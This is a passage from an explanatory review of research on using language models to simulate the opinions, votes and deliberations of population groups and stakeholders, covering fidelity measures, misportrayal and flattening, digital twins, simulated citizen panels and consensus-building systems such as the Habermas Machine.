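Looking for an answer everyone could accept can also produce vague advice. *MOREBENCH* reports that two Claude models from 2025, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4, often gave a detached analysis and recommended a "nuanced compromise" without concrete steps. Their reasoning met 32% and 39% of the criteria for helpful guidance, compared with 68% for GPT-5. Both models came out before the new constitution, in which Anthropic says being acceptable to many kinds of people doesn't mean being bland or refusing to take a position.

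## How closely do simulated views match those of real groups?

A model can list every stakeholder in a decision and still attribute views to them that they don't hold. *Fidelity* is how closely simulated views match the views real people express. To measure it, researchers ask a model and a sample of people the same questions. Researchers usually give the model a *persona prompt*, an instruction to answer as a described person or member of a group, such as a 60-year-old shopkeeper.

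### Four levels of fidelity

A simulation can match real people in the population's average answer, the spread of answers, the differences between groups, and each individual's answers. Suppose two shopkeepers and two residents rate a plan to pedestrianise their street from 1 (strongly against) to 5 (strongly in favour), and three simulations predict the ratings.

| | Real rating | Simulation A | Simulation B | Simulation C |
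|---|---|---|---|---|
| First shopkeeper | 1 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Second shopkeeper | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| First resident | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Second resident | 5 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Average of all four | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Shopkeepers' average | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Residents' average | 4 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

All three simulations get the population average right. Simulation A gives everyone that average, so it shows neither the spread of views nor the disagreement between the groups. Simulation B has the right spread, with one 1, two 3s and one 5, but wrongly shows the shopkeepers as the plan's supporters. Simulation C also gets each group's average right, but it gets every individual's view wrong.

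Simulation A gets two of the four people exactly right, which is better than simulation C, even though simulation A contains no information about who wants what. A score for individual accuracy therefore means little until we compare it with the score for giving everyone the same answer.

How closely simulated views need to match real ones depends on what a city plans to do with them. If it only wants to add up ratings, the simulation only has to match the average. The simulation has to match the spread of ratings if the city wants to find the median or count the people who are strongly against. It has to match the differences between groups if the city wants to compare residents' objections with shopkeepers'.

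### Silicon samples

In 2023 Lisa Argyle and co-authors gave GPT-3, an early language model, backstories based on the demographic details of real Americans and asked it for their opinions. According to *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues, 2026), these "silicon samples" came close to the real distribution of answers for some surveys and subgroups. The result encouraged many researchers to try simulated respondents. But Dahiya (2026) points out in *Mind the Gaps* that the study compared groups and didn't check whether the model matched individuals.

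*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, by Shibani Santurkar and co-authors, appeared the same year and was less encouraging. It measured how far models' distributions of answers were from those of real groups. In *Population Fidelity*, da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026) cite it among the studies in which models covered only a limited range of attitudes and misrepresented particular groups, and as evidence that persona prompts did not make models much more representative.

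Taday Morocho and colleagues gave two small models 31 questions from the American part of the World Values Survey, an international study of attitudes, with and without a persona describing the respondent's age, gender, income, religion and other details. Random choices would match 27.3% of the real answers. Llama-2-13B matched 37.0% without the persona and 36.6% with it, while Qwen3-4B matched 39.1% without it and 39.8% with it. The persona changed accuracy most in groups with few respondents, where estimates are least certain.

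### Misportrayal and flattening

In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) studied two ways simulated groups go wrong. They recruited 3,200 people in the United States, covering 16 identities defined by race, gender, age, disability, or race and gender together. Some participants answered as members of their own group, and others imitated a group they didn't belong to. Four models from 2023 (GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two models with 7 billion parameters) answered the same questions from each identity's perspective. Participants and models all answered in free text, which reveals more than multiple-choice answers.

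*Misportrayal* means simulating a group as outsiders see it instead of as its members see themselves. The team converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning. For each of the model's answers, they found the closest answer from a group member and the closest from an outsider. They counted it as misportrayal if the model's answers were significantly closer to the outsiders'. Five other measures were based on a different way of comparing meanings, on shared words, or on five-point ratings of the answers.

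One question asked what it is like to belong to the group in America today. Six measures and four models gave 24 comparisons for each identity. The models were significantly closer to outsiders in 23 of them for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. On political questions, with 48 comparisons per identity, the figures were 32 for non-binary people, 27 each for people with impaired vision and Generation Z, and 26 for women, but only 15 for White people. When GPT-4 discussed immigration as a person with impaired vision, its response focused on being unable to see the crowds at the border.

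The team found no misportrayal when the task was to judge whether a message was toxic or to rephrase something positively. Identity made little difference to the answers in these narrower tasks, so there was little for the models to misportray.

*Flattening* means simulating a group as more uniform than it is. All four models gave less varied answers than real group members on nearly every measure. Across 100 answers, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 tended to use only three of the five possible ratings. When simulating non-binary people, models often described the difficulty of having their pronouns ignored, as though everyone in the group used the same ones. One real participant explained that they used both "he" and "they".

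### Why training on text might cause both

Online text rarely identifies its author, and text that names a group may well have been written by an outsider. A prompt that mentions "a person with impaired vision" may therefore lead a model to draw on what others write about people with impaired vision. Wang and colleagues suggest that this affects groups that outsiders discuss more than members do. White Americans, for example, seldom mention being White, while other people may mention it more often.

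They attribute flattening to a training objective that rewards models for predicting likely text. This explanation seems incomplete. The usual objective, cross-entropy, penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the text that came next. If 60% of a group's statements favour a plan, predicting 60% gives an average penalty of 0.67, and predicting 90% gives 0.98. A model therefore gets the lowest penalty by matching the real split, at least when it can tell which group is speaking.

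Later training probably adds to the problem. Dahiya notes that preference training sharply reduces the variety of models' outputs. As the college chatbot example showed, it can turn a modest lead for one answer into near-unanimity.

Wang and colleagues tried a partial fix for each problem. To reduce misportrayal, they replaced labels such as "Black man" with names such as Darnell Pierre, because online text more often includes its author's name than the author's race. This often brought the simulated answers of Black men and women closer to those of real Black men and women, though the match was still imperfect. It helped less for White people, and a name can't indicate that someone has impaired vision, one of the identities the models misportrayed most.

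To reduce flattening, the team raised the *temperature*, a setting that controls how often a model chooses less likely words. GPT-4's word choice became as varied as people's only at a temperature of 1.4, when its text was turning into nonsense. Even then, its answers varied less in meaning than people's did.

A model can also be wrong about what outsiders think of a group. In *Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates*, Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues compared five open models with 193 people on stereotypes of 50 groups. The models rated historically marginalised groups, such as Black, gay and transgender women, more negatively than the people did, and rated privileged groups more positively. They also matched people's ratings much better for some groups than for others.

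### Newer models and smaller groups

Wang and colleagues expected both problems to persist in newer models trained in the same way. Da Silva and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, six open models with about 2 to 31 billion parameters, and an older model for comparison. They used World Values Survey questions about happiness, political ideology, religious attendance and trust in others. They divided respondents from five countries into as many as 687 groups by country, year of survey, sex, age, education, employment and marital status.

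Each simulation received three scores between 0 and 1:

- *Accuracy* is 1 minus the average distance between a group's real distribution of answers and the simulated one.
- *Adaptability* compares how much answers vary between groups. A simulation with half or twice the real variation scores 0.5.
- *Structure* is the correlation between real and simulated differences across all pairs of groups. It is high if the groups that disagree most in the survey also disagree most in the simulation, and a negative correlation counts as 0.

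The overall score is the cube root of the three multiplied together, so a simulation that fails completely on one of them gets 0.

The models' median accuracy was 0.83, lower than the 0.85 to 0.92 scored by giving every group the survey's average distribution. This baseline did at least as well as the models in 157 of 164 tests. The models' median structure score was only 0.06. Most models varied their answers too little between groups. In nine of 52 tests of models without extra training, the answers varied too much, but only one of those nine had a structure correlation above 0.1. As in simulation B, the disagreement these models produced was between the wrong people.

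Results from Europe are more encouraging. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, Imam (2026) gave models the real national result for each question and asked them to predict a group's answers. The models were scored on whether they predicted the direction of 382 group differences that were too large to be sampling noise, with half a point for predicting no difference. Claude Opus 5 scored 83% and Opus 5.5 scored 81%. A statistical model that applied each group's usual departure from the national result scored 77%. Imam's own model, fine-tuned on more than 12 million published group results, scored 84%. Imam founded the company that sells simulations based on that model, but the general-purpose Claude models did about as well.

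Imam's task was easier in some ways. The models were given the correct national answer and had to predict how a fairly broad group differed from it. The models that da Silva and colleagues tested had no real answers in the prompt and had to reproduce how hundreds of narrow groups compared with one another. Most of those models were also much smaller than Claude. If a city already has a citywide survey, a strong model may be able to predict whether older people oppose a plan more than average. This doesn't mean that it could reconstruct the city's disagreements without survey data.

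Most studies cover Western countries, but Özkan (2026), in *Distribution-First Population Simulation*, built personas from 2,414 respondents to the Turkish part of the World Values Survey. In three models, ordinary persona simulation produced a spread of answers only 40% to 56% as wide as the real one. Changing the temperature made no difference, because a higher temperature makes each persona's answers more random but doesn't add the missing variation between personas.

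Özkan also asked the models to estimate what share of the population would choose each answer. These estimates were 7 to 10 points closer to the real distribution, on a scale of 100, but their spread was 26% to 37% too wide. In another test, characters individually chose how to react to an everyday scenario. On average, 69% of them chose the same option, while the most popular option got only 36% in the model's direct estimate. No real people answered these scenarios, so the test can't establish which method is more accurate.

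A comparison with a real election gave a clearer result. When the simulated characters voted based on their survey answers, the largest party received 88.0% of the vote, compared with 42.6% in the real election. The direct estimate was close to the real result, but the election took place before the model's training ended, so Özkan attributes that accuracy to recall. Any test based on published surveys carries the same risk, because the results may be in the model's training data.

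### Information that a model doesn't use

Models might miss group differences because they learned too little about them in training, or because they don't use what they learned when they answer. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) investigated this in Mistral-7B, a small model.

Robbani took 169 groups defined by two traits, such as Asian Hindus or Democrats aged 18 to 29, and measured how much each pair of groups disagreed in Pew Research Center surveys of Americans. Robbani then described each group to the model and recorded the model's internal activity at 1,089 places. The activity at a given place largely matched the survey disagreements if the pairs that disagreed most also produced the most different activity there.

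The correlation between the two sets of differences reached 0.63 in the best places, even after Robbani corrected for the luck of picking the best of many candidates. The match was weakest for groups defined by race and religion. A second family of models had a similar arrangement.

The identity given in the prompt had very little effect on the model's answers. Robbani replaced the entire identity with that of another group and measured how much closer the model's prediction came to the second group's real answers. The average improvement was about 0.004, which is less than 2% of the total error of about 0.37. In one example, the real gap between two age groups was 11 points, but the model's answers differed by only 1.7 points. The improvement was slightly larger for a version of the model trained to follow instructions, at 3.9% of its error.

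A simple statistical tool that predicted a group's opinions from the model's internal activity came 21% to 31% closer to the survey results than the model's own answers did. Robbani got better predictions without the model, by averaging other groups' real answers to the same question. For groups defined by age and party, the average error was 0.30 for the model's answers, 0.21 for the statistical tool and 0.13 for the other groups' average. The model's internal arrangement of the groups was accurate over hundreds of questions, but too imprecise to show which groups would favour a particular policy.

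This is good evidence that a model can encode group differences without using them. It doesn't show that large models have this problem to the same degree. Robbani tested what drives the answers only in Mistral-7B and its instruction-following version, and the Claude models in Imam's study clearly responded to descriptions of groups.

### How people split over moral dilemmas

Moral questions add a further difficulty because people often disagree even when they have read the same story. For *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) collected 1,618 dilemmas from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. They had a model rewrite each one without the forum's usual language. They then compared the share of forum users who found the behaviour acceptable with how often a model did when asked repeatedly.

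The GPT models, including GPT-4o-mini and o3-mini, were off by an average of 25 percentage points. Claude models were off by 28 points, as were models with personas that matched the forum's mix of ages and genders. A "council" that pooled answers from different models had the smallest error, at 22 points.

Models matched users' views well where nearly everyone agreed. Where users were almost evenly split (between 50–50 and 60–40), the GPT models were off by about 34 points, because they often kept giving the same verdict. Tossing a coin for each verdict would have given a 50–50 split in the long run, which is at most 10 points off.

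The models' reasons were also less varied than people's. Ten values, including autonomy, care and well-being, made up 81.6% of those the models mentioned, while the ten most common values in people's explanations made up 35.2%.

To widen the range, Russo and colleagues counted how often people had mentioned each value when discussing a topic. They then sampled sets of values in those proportions and told the model to judge the dilemma by one set at a time. The average error fell from 22 points with the council to 8. Where people disagreed most, it fell from 31 to 5. On 300 new dilemmas from the same forum, the error was 11 points, compared with 24 for the council.

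The improvement is large, but it was measured against models that have since been replaced by much stronger ones. The method also depended on thousands of explanations from real people, so a city could use it only if it already had a good record of the reasons its residents give.

### Longer descriptions and real data

Adding invented detail to a persona can make a simulation worse. Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, began with personas that had only an age and a gender, then added education, a decision-making style, and a background. In one model with 72 billion parameters, the added details brought the personas' internal representations about 60% closer together. In a marketing test, personas with only an age and a gender predicted people's responses with 61.8% accuracy, compared with 50.7% for detailed customer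 profiles written by experts. In Özkan's study, giving characters a backstory reduced fidelity by 10 or 11 points.

Extra imagining didn't help the couples in Eyal and colleagues' study either, but asking did. Models also improve when real people supply the details.

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) simulated 1,052 American adults. Each participant talked to an AI interviewer for about two hours about their life and views, then completed surveys and experiments. The current version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5 to predict each person's answers to 150 questions from the long-running US General Social Survey. The team withheld the answers it was testing from the model and removed questions that overlapped heavily with the interview.

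| Basis for the prediction | Match with the person's answers |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 35.0% |
| Most common answer, given to everyone | 59.3% |
| Demographic details | 60.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Predicting people's answers from demographic details worked barely better than giving everyone the most common answer. Using the interview and survey together closed about two thirds of the gap between how well demographic details predicted people's answers and how consistent people were in their own answers.

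An earlier version of the study became known for a figure of 85%. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that this was the simulations' accuracy divided by the accuracy with which participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later, not the share of answers the simulations got right. If we divide the new figures by 79.5% in the same way, simulations based on the combined data score 92% and those based on demographic details score 76%. Always guessing the most common answer scores 75%, so a simulation can reach that score without distinguishing between participants.

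Richer data also brought the spread of simulated answers closer to that of the real participants. The standard deviation was 70% of the real one with demographic details and 87% with the interview and survey. The demographic simulations also tied people's attitudes too closely to their ideology. The average correlation between the two was 0.57 in those simulations, 0.38 with the richer data and 0.26 among the real participants.

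The interviews worked partly because they contained answers to some of the questions. Park and colleagues estimate that the transcripts directly stated the answer to about one in ten questions and gave a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For instance, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably doesn't have a supervisor at work. A shorter interview might be nearly as useful, since accuracy was still 67.1% after the team removed a random 80% of each transcript.

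### Digital twins and fine-tuning

In this research, a *digital twin* is a simulation of a particular person based on answers they have already given. Dahiya reports that twins in a project called Twin-2K-500 scored 0.717 for accuracy, or 88% of the human ceiling. Accuracy here is 1 minus the average error, with the error expressed as a fraction of the scale's range. By this measure, simulation A in the street example would score 0.75 for giving all four people a 3, because their real ratings are on average one point away on a scale with a range of four points.

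A follow-up study asked the same people and their twins about new material. The two sets of answers had an average correlation of only about 0.20, so the twins accounted for around 4% of the variation between people. According to Özkan, the twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of 164 outcomes. Twins may do much better on questions like those they were built from than on a proposal that nobody has discussed before.

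Fine-tuning changes the model instead of the prompt. Park and colleagues trained an open model with 27 billion parameters on other participants' answers to the questions it would be tested on. When also given interviews and surveys, the trained model was 75.2% accurate, up from 69.0% without the training. With demographic details alone, the trained model reached 62.2%, so most of the benefit depended on knowing more about each person. A conventional statistical method that also learned from other participants' answers reached 72.6% using survey answers and demographic details.

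Training a model on a country's average answers may not help it represent the groups within that country more accurately. Da Silva and colleagues fine-tuned six models on Mexican survey data and compared them with the originals. The fine-tuned models' average answers were closer to the Mexican average by 0.038 on a scale from 0 to 1, but their overall fidelity score within Mexico was 0.010 lower.

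Imam fine-tuned a model on groups' answers and got better results. On new questions, nearly all from familiar surveys, the fine-tuned model's error was 12% lower than the statistical model's and 19% lower than the national result's. But the Claude models were more accurate than the fine-tuned model on new questions. On a transit operator's survey that was unlike the training data, an earlier version of the fine-tuned model made predictions that were less accurate than the unadjusted starting estimate.

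### Predicting what people will do

A city may also want to know how people will behave after a decision, for instance whether they will stop visiting a pedestrianised street. Interviews and surveys helped Park and colleagues much less in predicting behaviour. Participants played five games in which they could share or keep real money. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations' average error in predicting their choices was 0.27 with demographic details and 0.29 with the interview and survey. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and participants' own choices differed by 0.21 when they repeated the games two weeks later. The simulated players' choices were too close to those that would earn them the most.

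The simulations also exaggerated how strongly people respond to a change. Across five psychology experiments, the typical simulated effect was 8.2 times too large when the simulations used demographic details and 4.9 times too large when they used the richer data.

Imam tried a case much like the shopping street, in which part of a metro line is due to close for several months. A standard formula for how travellers respond to delays predicted that 9.3% of affected riders would change their behaviour. When the fine-tuned model used this estimate as a starting point, it predicted 11.8%. Without a starting point, it predicted 45%, and the length of the delay made hardly any difference to its answers. The closure hasn't happened yet, so there is no real figure to compare these with. But a city that relied on the model alone would plan for nearly four times as many people to change how they travel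 as a city that gave the model the formula's estimate.

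## What happens when simulated stakeholders vote or deliberate?

When a city adds up predicted ratings, a small error in the ratings causes a small error in the total. Under a voting rule, a wrong ballot often makes no difference, but one more can change the winner.

### From a wrong ranking to a wrong winner

The residents of the shopping street rank pedestrianising first, keeping the cars second and the bus lane last (P, K, B). Suppose a model instead assigns them the commuters' ranking (B, P, K).

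| Contest | Result with the real rankings | Result with the residents' ranking wrong |
|---|---|---|
| K or B | K wins, 65 to 35 | B wins, 60 to 40 |
| B or P | B wins, 75 to 25 | B wins, 100 to 0 |
| P or K | P wins, 60 to 40 | P wins, 60 to 40 |

The cycle vanishes, as it did with the earlier wrong guess of P, B, K, but this time B also wins under plurality, so all three rules select B. With the real rankings, the rules disagreed, so the city could at least see that the choice was hard. Trying several rules helps a city find out whether its choice of rule matters, but not whether the ballots are wrong.

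The damage depends on whether the errors are independent. Suppose the model simulates 25 residents one at a time, and each has a 40% chance of getting the wrong ranking. B becomes the pairwise winner only if at least 16 of the 25 are wrong, which happens about 1% of the time. But if the model makes one guess about residents and applies it to all 25, B wins 40% of the time. Adding more simulated residents reduces the chance of a wrong result only when the errors are independent.

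A simulated vote can go wrong even if the model is right about what most people in each group want. For example, if 55%, 55% and 10% of people in three equal-sized groups support a plan, overall support is 40% and the plan should fail. But if the model simulates one typical member of each group, the plan passes by two votes to one. A hundred personas per group would give the same result if they all expressed their group's majority view, and models tend to make groups too uniform. It would be safer to ask the model what share of each group supports the plan and then combine the shares, though those estimates can be wrong too.

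### A simulated survey in South Korea

Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, tested whether simulated people vote and deliberate like a real public. They put eight policy questions from two national surveys to 640 Korean personas, balanced by sex, age, education and region. Each question offered two positions, such as putting environmental protection or economic growth first.

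With OpenAI's GPT-6-sol, the main model in the study, the share of personas choosing a position differed from the share of survey respondents by an average of 31 percentage points. Many of the personas' answers were far more lopsided than the respondents'. Nearly all personas preferred flexible work for parents to higher parental-leave benefits, compared with 61% of respondents, and only 11% preferred tax benefits to cash support for families, compared with 56% of respondents.

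A majority vote hides some of these errors and magnifies others. The majority of personas agreed with the majority of survey respondents on five of the eight questions, including the one about parents' work, despite its 39-point gap. On the other three, a vote among the personas would have chosen the less popular position, although the real public was split 51 to 49 on one of them.

The personas were no better than chance at showing which groups favour a position more. In 110 comparisons between demographic groups, they matched the direction of the real difference 49 times, reversed it 51 times and showed no difference 10 times. Small survey differences may be partly noise, but the personas did no better on the 39 differences above five points, matching 14 and reversing 19.

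Jang and colleagues tested several possible explanations for the gap. It averaged 41 points without any persona. Adding age, sex, education and region reduced it to 30, and it was 31 with a life story added. Giving the personas the original questionnaire, with all its answer options, didn't reduce the gap. American personas answering American survey questions had a gap of 33 points. On the Korean questions, the gap ranged from 23 to 31 points across six models, and none of the six got the direction of most group differences right.

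These results are much worse than Imam's for Europe, but Imam's models started from the real national result. The models in the Korean study had no survey results in the prompt, and Jang and colleagues had turned off the models' extended reasoning.

### Changing sides without hearing the other side

Jang and colleagues then put the personas into discussions. Each "room" had six agents, usually three on each side according to their own survey answers. The agents spoke once per round for three rounds and could read everything said so far. They privately chose a position before the debate and after each round.

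The transcripts looked like real deliberation. Agents responded to one another, stayed respectful and gave more reasons as the debate went on. Between 35% and 50% of the agents changed sides, and most groups that started evenly split ended with a clear majority.

To test whether the discussion had caused these changes, the team ran the same rooms again as *sealed monologues*, in which each agent saw only its own earlier contributions. Across the six models, 41% to 50% of agents changed sides in the debates and 39% to 44% did so in the monologues. For five of the models, the average final split was almost the same in the debates and the monologues.

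The other agents had some influence. With GPT-6-sol, switching from monologue to debate changed the final count in a room by about a third of an agent more than rerunning the same monologue did. Most of that influence was on the one question where the personas had been fairly evenly divided.

In another control, agents answered the same survey question again without speaking. GPT-6-sol agents changed 16% of their answers, but the rooms stayed close to evenly split. Writing out their own arguments therefore seems to move agents in the same direction, whether or not anyone replies. On six of seven questions, rooms ended with similar distributions of answers whether they began evenly split or unanimous on either side.

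One line in the prompt also had a large effect on how many agents changed sides. When the first speaking prompt reminded agents which side they were on, the share who changed sides fell from 40–50% to 0–27%, depending on the model. With GPT-6-sol it fell almost to zero. A city could therefore make its simulated citizens look open-minded or stubborn by omitting or including that line.

Reading the transcripts wouldn't expose the problem. Two other models scored the debates on respect, concern for the common good, engagement with others and the quality of the reasons given. On every measure except concern for the common good, debates in which nobody changed sides scored at least as high as debates with many changes of side.

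### A simulated panel and the real one

In 2017 a South Korean citizens' panel considered whether to resume or halt construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. The organisers surveyed the panel at the start, after it had received information, and after a three-day deliberation session. They also released individual records from the first survey.

Jang and colleagues built agents from 498 of those records, chosen to match the panel's initial opinions, sex and age. Each agent's profile gave the respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party affiliation, but not their answer. The agents read short summaries of both sides' arguments and then debated in 83 groups of six. The table shows the percentage of those who took a side who favoured resuming construction.

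| | At the start | After reading the arguments | After deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Real panel** | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 |

In all six models, the agents ended with a majority for halting construction, while the real panel favoured resuming it. Initial support for resuming ranged from 29% to 89% across the models, so readers could easily mistake their final agreement for a reliable finding. The agents also ended with a majority for halting in every model when they produced sealed monologues.

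The agents were better than the personas in the national survey at predicting which of two groups would be more supportive. Where two groups of real respondents differed by more than five points at the start, the models put them in the right order in at least 17 of 21 comparisons. This may be because the profiles included party affiliation. But the models' estimates of each group's support were off by 10 to 32 points on average.

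When asked directly, all six models could identify which way the real panel had decided. To check whether this information had affected the agents, the team gave the reactors a fictional name. After the change, no model came more than two points closer to the real result, and three moved further away.

Reminding agents of their respondent's real first answer raised the final share in favor of resuming to between 43% and 54%. Five of the six models then had a majority for resuming, but mostly because agents sided with the answer in the reminder.

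A further experiment suggests why agents learn so little from one another. Agents read the same argument against their position, but with different labels saying who had made it. With GPT-6-sol, 93% of agents switched sides when the label attributed the argument to their own previous turn, 75% when there was no label, 34% when it was attributed to an expert, and 18% when it was attributed to another participant. In every model, agents were less likely to accept an argument attributed to another participant than the same argument with no label. This is a serious flaw in a simulation of deliberation, because the purpose of deliberation is to let participants learn from each other.

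The comparison with the real panel has limits. The real session lasted three days and included expert presentations, questions and moderators, whereas the agents read two short summaries and spoke three times. Five facts are also a thin description of a person. The study covers three policy areas in one country, and models that reason at length might behave differently. Even so, the agents' starting opinions were wrong in five of the six models, so a longer debate would still have begun from wrong opinions.

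Jang and colleagues suggest using simulated debates to find arguments rather than to predict opinions. GPT-6-sol's agents gave an average of 2.3 distinct reasons in their first turn and 4.1 over the whole debate, and about three quarters gave reasons for both sides. A city could use these reasons to find considerations it had overlooked, and it could judge an argument about night-time deliveries on its merits without knowing how many shopkeepers would make it. But the surveys recorded only opinions, so the study couldn't test whether the agents' reasons cover those that real people have.

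### Moral judgments in groups of agents

Discussion can also change which actions models rate as morally acceptable. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) had six models judge moral dilemmas, either alone or in groups of two or three copies of the same model. The groups discussed each dilemma for six rounds and tried to reach a shared judgment. Each copy then privately rated how acceptable the action was, from 1 to 7.

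Models were more willing in groups than alone to accept direct harm to one person for the benefit of others, such as pushing someone to their death to save five people. In these personal dilemmas, the odds of a higher rating were about 1.8 times as great in a group. Ratings did not change significantly when the harm was less direct, such as flipping a switch that kills one person and saves many. The shift was largest in Gemma3 and Qwen3, and in GPT-4.1 it was significant only in groups of three.

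Human groups shift in a similar direction. One study that Keshmirian and colleagues cite found that people in groups pay more attention to consequences, without caring less about moral rules. The models' reasons for shifting appear to vary. GPT-4.1 became more willing to break a rule when doing so had the best consequences, while groups of Llama3.3 also became more favourable to some actions with worse outcomes. There is mixed evidence that groups become more impartial, since impartiality increased when all the models were analysed together, but no individual model showed a significant increase.

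The experiment compared only solo judgments with group discussions, so it doesn't answer a question raised by the Korean study: whether a single model would shift just as much if it wrote about the same dilemma for six rounds. The agents also didn't represent anybody, so we can't assume that simulated shopkeepers and residents would behave in the same way. If they did, a discussion could weaken the protection of whoever had the most to lose, and a developer who had tested the model only on its own wouldn't know this.

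### Predicting when people change their minds

To simulate a debate, a model has to predict how each person would respond to each argument. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) tested this step separately. The researchers asked 391 people in the United Kingdom for their views on a universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs. For each topic, participants read three Reddit comments and then gave their view again. Six models simulated each participant, using the person's demographic details, personality traits and familiarity with the topic.

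When the models were also given a participant's starting view, their predictions of the final view were off by an average of 0.64 to 0.90 points on a five-point scale. Five of the six models showed no consistent bias in either direction. But people often kept their starting view, so a model given that view already has much of the answer. The models couldn't predict starting views from personal details, and they couldn't predict final views without the actual starting views.

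Even with the right starting views, simulated participants changed their minds more often than real ones, but by smaller amounts. Most models also gave too many neutral answers. Real participants disagreed more than simulated ones about which comments were convincing.

Pohl and colleagues warn of what they call *simulation drift*. In a debate with several rounds, each round starts from the views produced by the last. Even if the simulation begins with real opinions, errors can accumulate until the agents start a round with views too inaccurate to support accurate predictions. A city could reduce the problem by surveying residents first, but only the first round would start from their real answers.

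*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) tested eight models on replies from a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and publicly acknowledge replies that change their minds. The test paired 3,016 successful replies with unsuccessful replies to the same posts. The models played the original poster and judged whether each reply had changed the poster's view. They were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

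The models made different kinds of mistakes. GLM-4.7 mostly rejected arguments that had persuaded the real person, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite mostly accepted arguments that hadn't. But the models agreed with one another considerably more than they agreed with people. They favoured replies that stayed close to the original post, whereas people were more likely to be persuaded by something new. If several models agree in a simulated debate, their agreement may therefore only reflect a bias they share.

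### Starting from what participants say

Other systems simulate less. They begin with opinions that participants have written themselves and predict how those people would respond to something new.

The best-known system is the *Habermas Machine*, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024) built to write a statement that a small group can endorse. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) introduces a method for summarising a larger population's opinions in several statements. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (*Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, 2025) trained models to stand in for participants during one step of a discussion.

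| | What people provide | What the model predicts | How the system combines it | How researchers checked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habermas Machine | A written opinion, then a critique | Each person's ranking of draft statements | A ranked vote | The same people ranked and rated the statements |
| Generative social choice | Survey answers and ratings of example statements | Each person's rating of a new statement | A proportional rule, so that each statement represents an equal share of people | Predictions of known ratings, and a survey of new people |
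| Digital representatives | A written opinion | The person's critique of a draft | A trained mediator model rewrites the draft | Another model estimated how much participants would agree |

### The Habermas Machine

Participants in groups of about five spent a few minutes writing their opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model then wrote many possible group statements. A second model predicted how each participant would rank them, and the system combined these rankings using the *Schulze method*. This rule compares options in pairs, prevents near-identical statements from splitting the vote, and resolves cycles. When three options form a cycle, it effectively ignores the narrowest majority. In the shopping street example, that is the 60 to 40 majority for P over K, so the cars would stay.

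The simulated election produced only a shortlist. Participants then ranked the shortlisted statements themselves and criticized the winner. The system used their critiques to write new versions, and participants voted again.

To test the system against people, Tessler and colleagues trained some participants as mediators and offered them a bonus for writing statements that their group preferred. Groups chose the system's statement over the human mediator's 56% of the time. The system's statements were longer, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. The mediators weren't professionals, so this isn't evidence that the system would outperform an experienced one.

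Discussion also moved more of each group to the same side of an issue, widening the gap between the two sides' shares by about eight percentage points on average. In a separate experiment, people who only read one another's opinions did not converge, so the mediation made a difference. In the Korean simulation, by contrast, agents' views shifted about as much without any exchange.

The system gave some protection to minorities. The researchers converted each opinion and statement into numbers representing its position on the issue, and estimated how much weight each side had in the statements. Minorities made up 29% of a group on average, and their weight rose from 0.29 in the first statement to 0.36 after the critiques.

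Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that the simulated election contributed more to people's endorsement than the system's other parts, so the accuracy of its predictions matters a great deal. If the predictions are less accurate for people who write in non-standard English, for example, those people have less influence on which statements are shortlisted, and participants can vote only on shortlisted statements. Tessler and colleagues suggest showing participants their predicted rankings so that they can correct mistakes, and asking for more information when the model's prediction for someone is uncertain.

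Another objection, which *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) attributes to Volpe, is that a system designed to maximise consensus may conflict with Habermas's own view of deliberation, which doesn't require steering people towards agreement. Participants may endorse a carefully worded statement and still disagree about what the city should do.

### Generative social choice

Fish and colleagues avoid part of this problem by producing several statements. In their main experiment, 100 Americans wrote about abortion policy and rated five example statements. GPT-4o used each person's answers to predict how well a new statement would capture their view. The system then chose five statements, each meant to represent 20 people:

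1. Find a statement that 20 people would rate highly, judging it by the lowest rating among those 20.
2. Add it to the list and set those 20 people aside.
3. Repeat with the people who are left.

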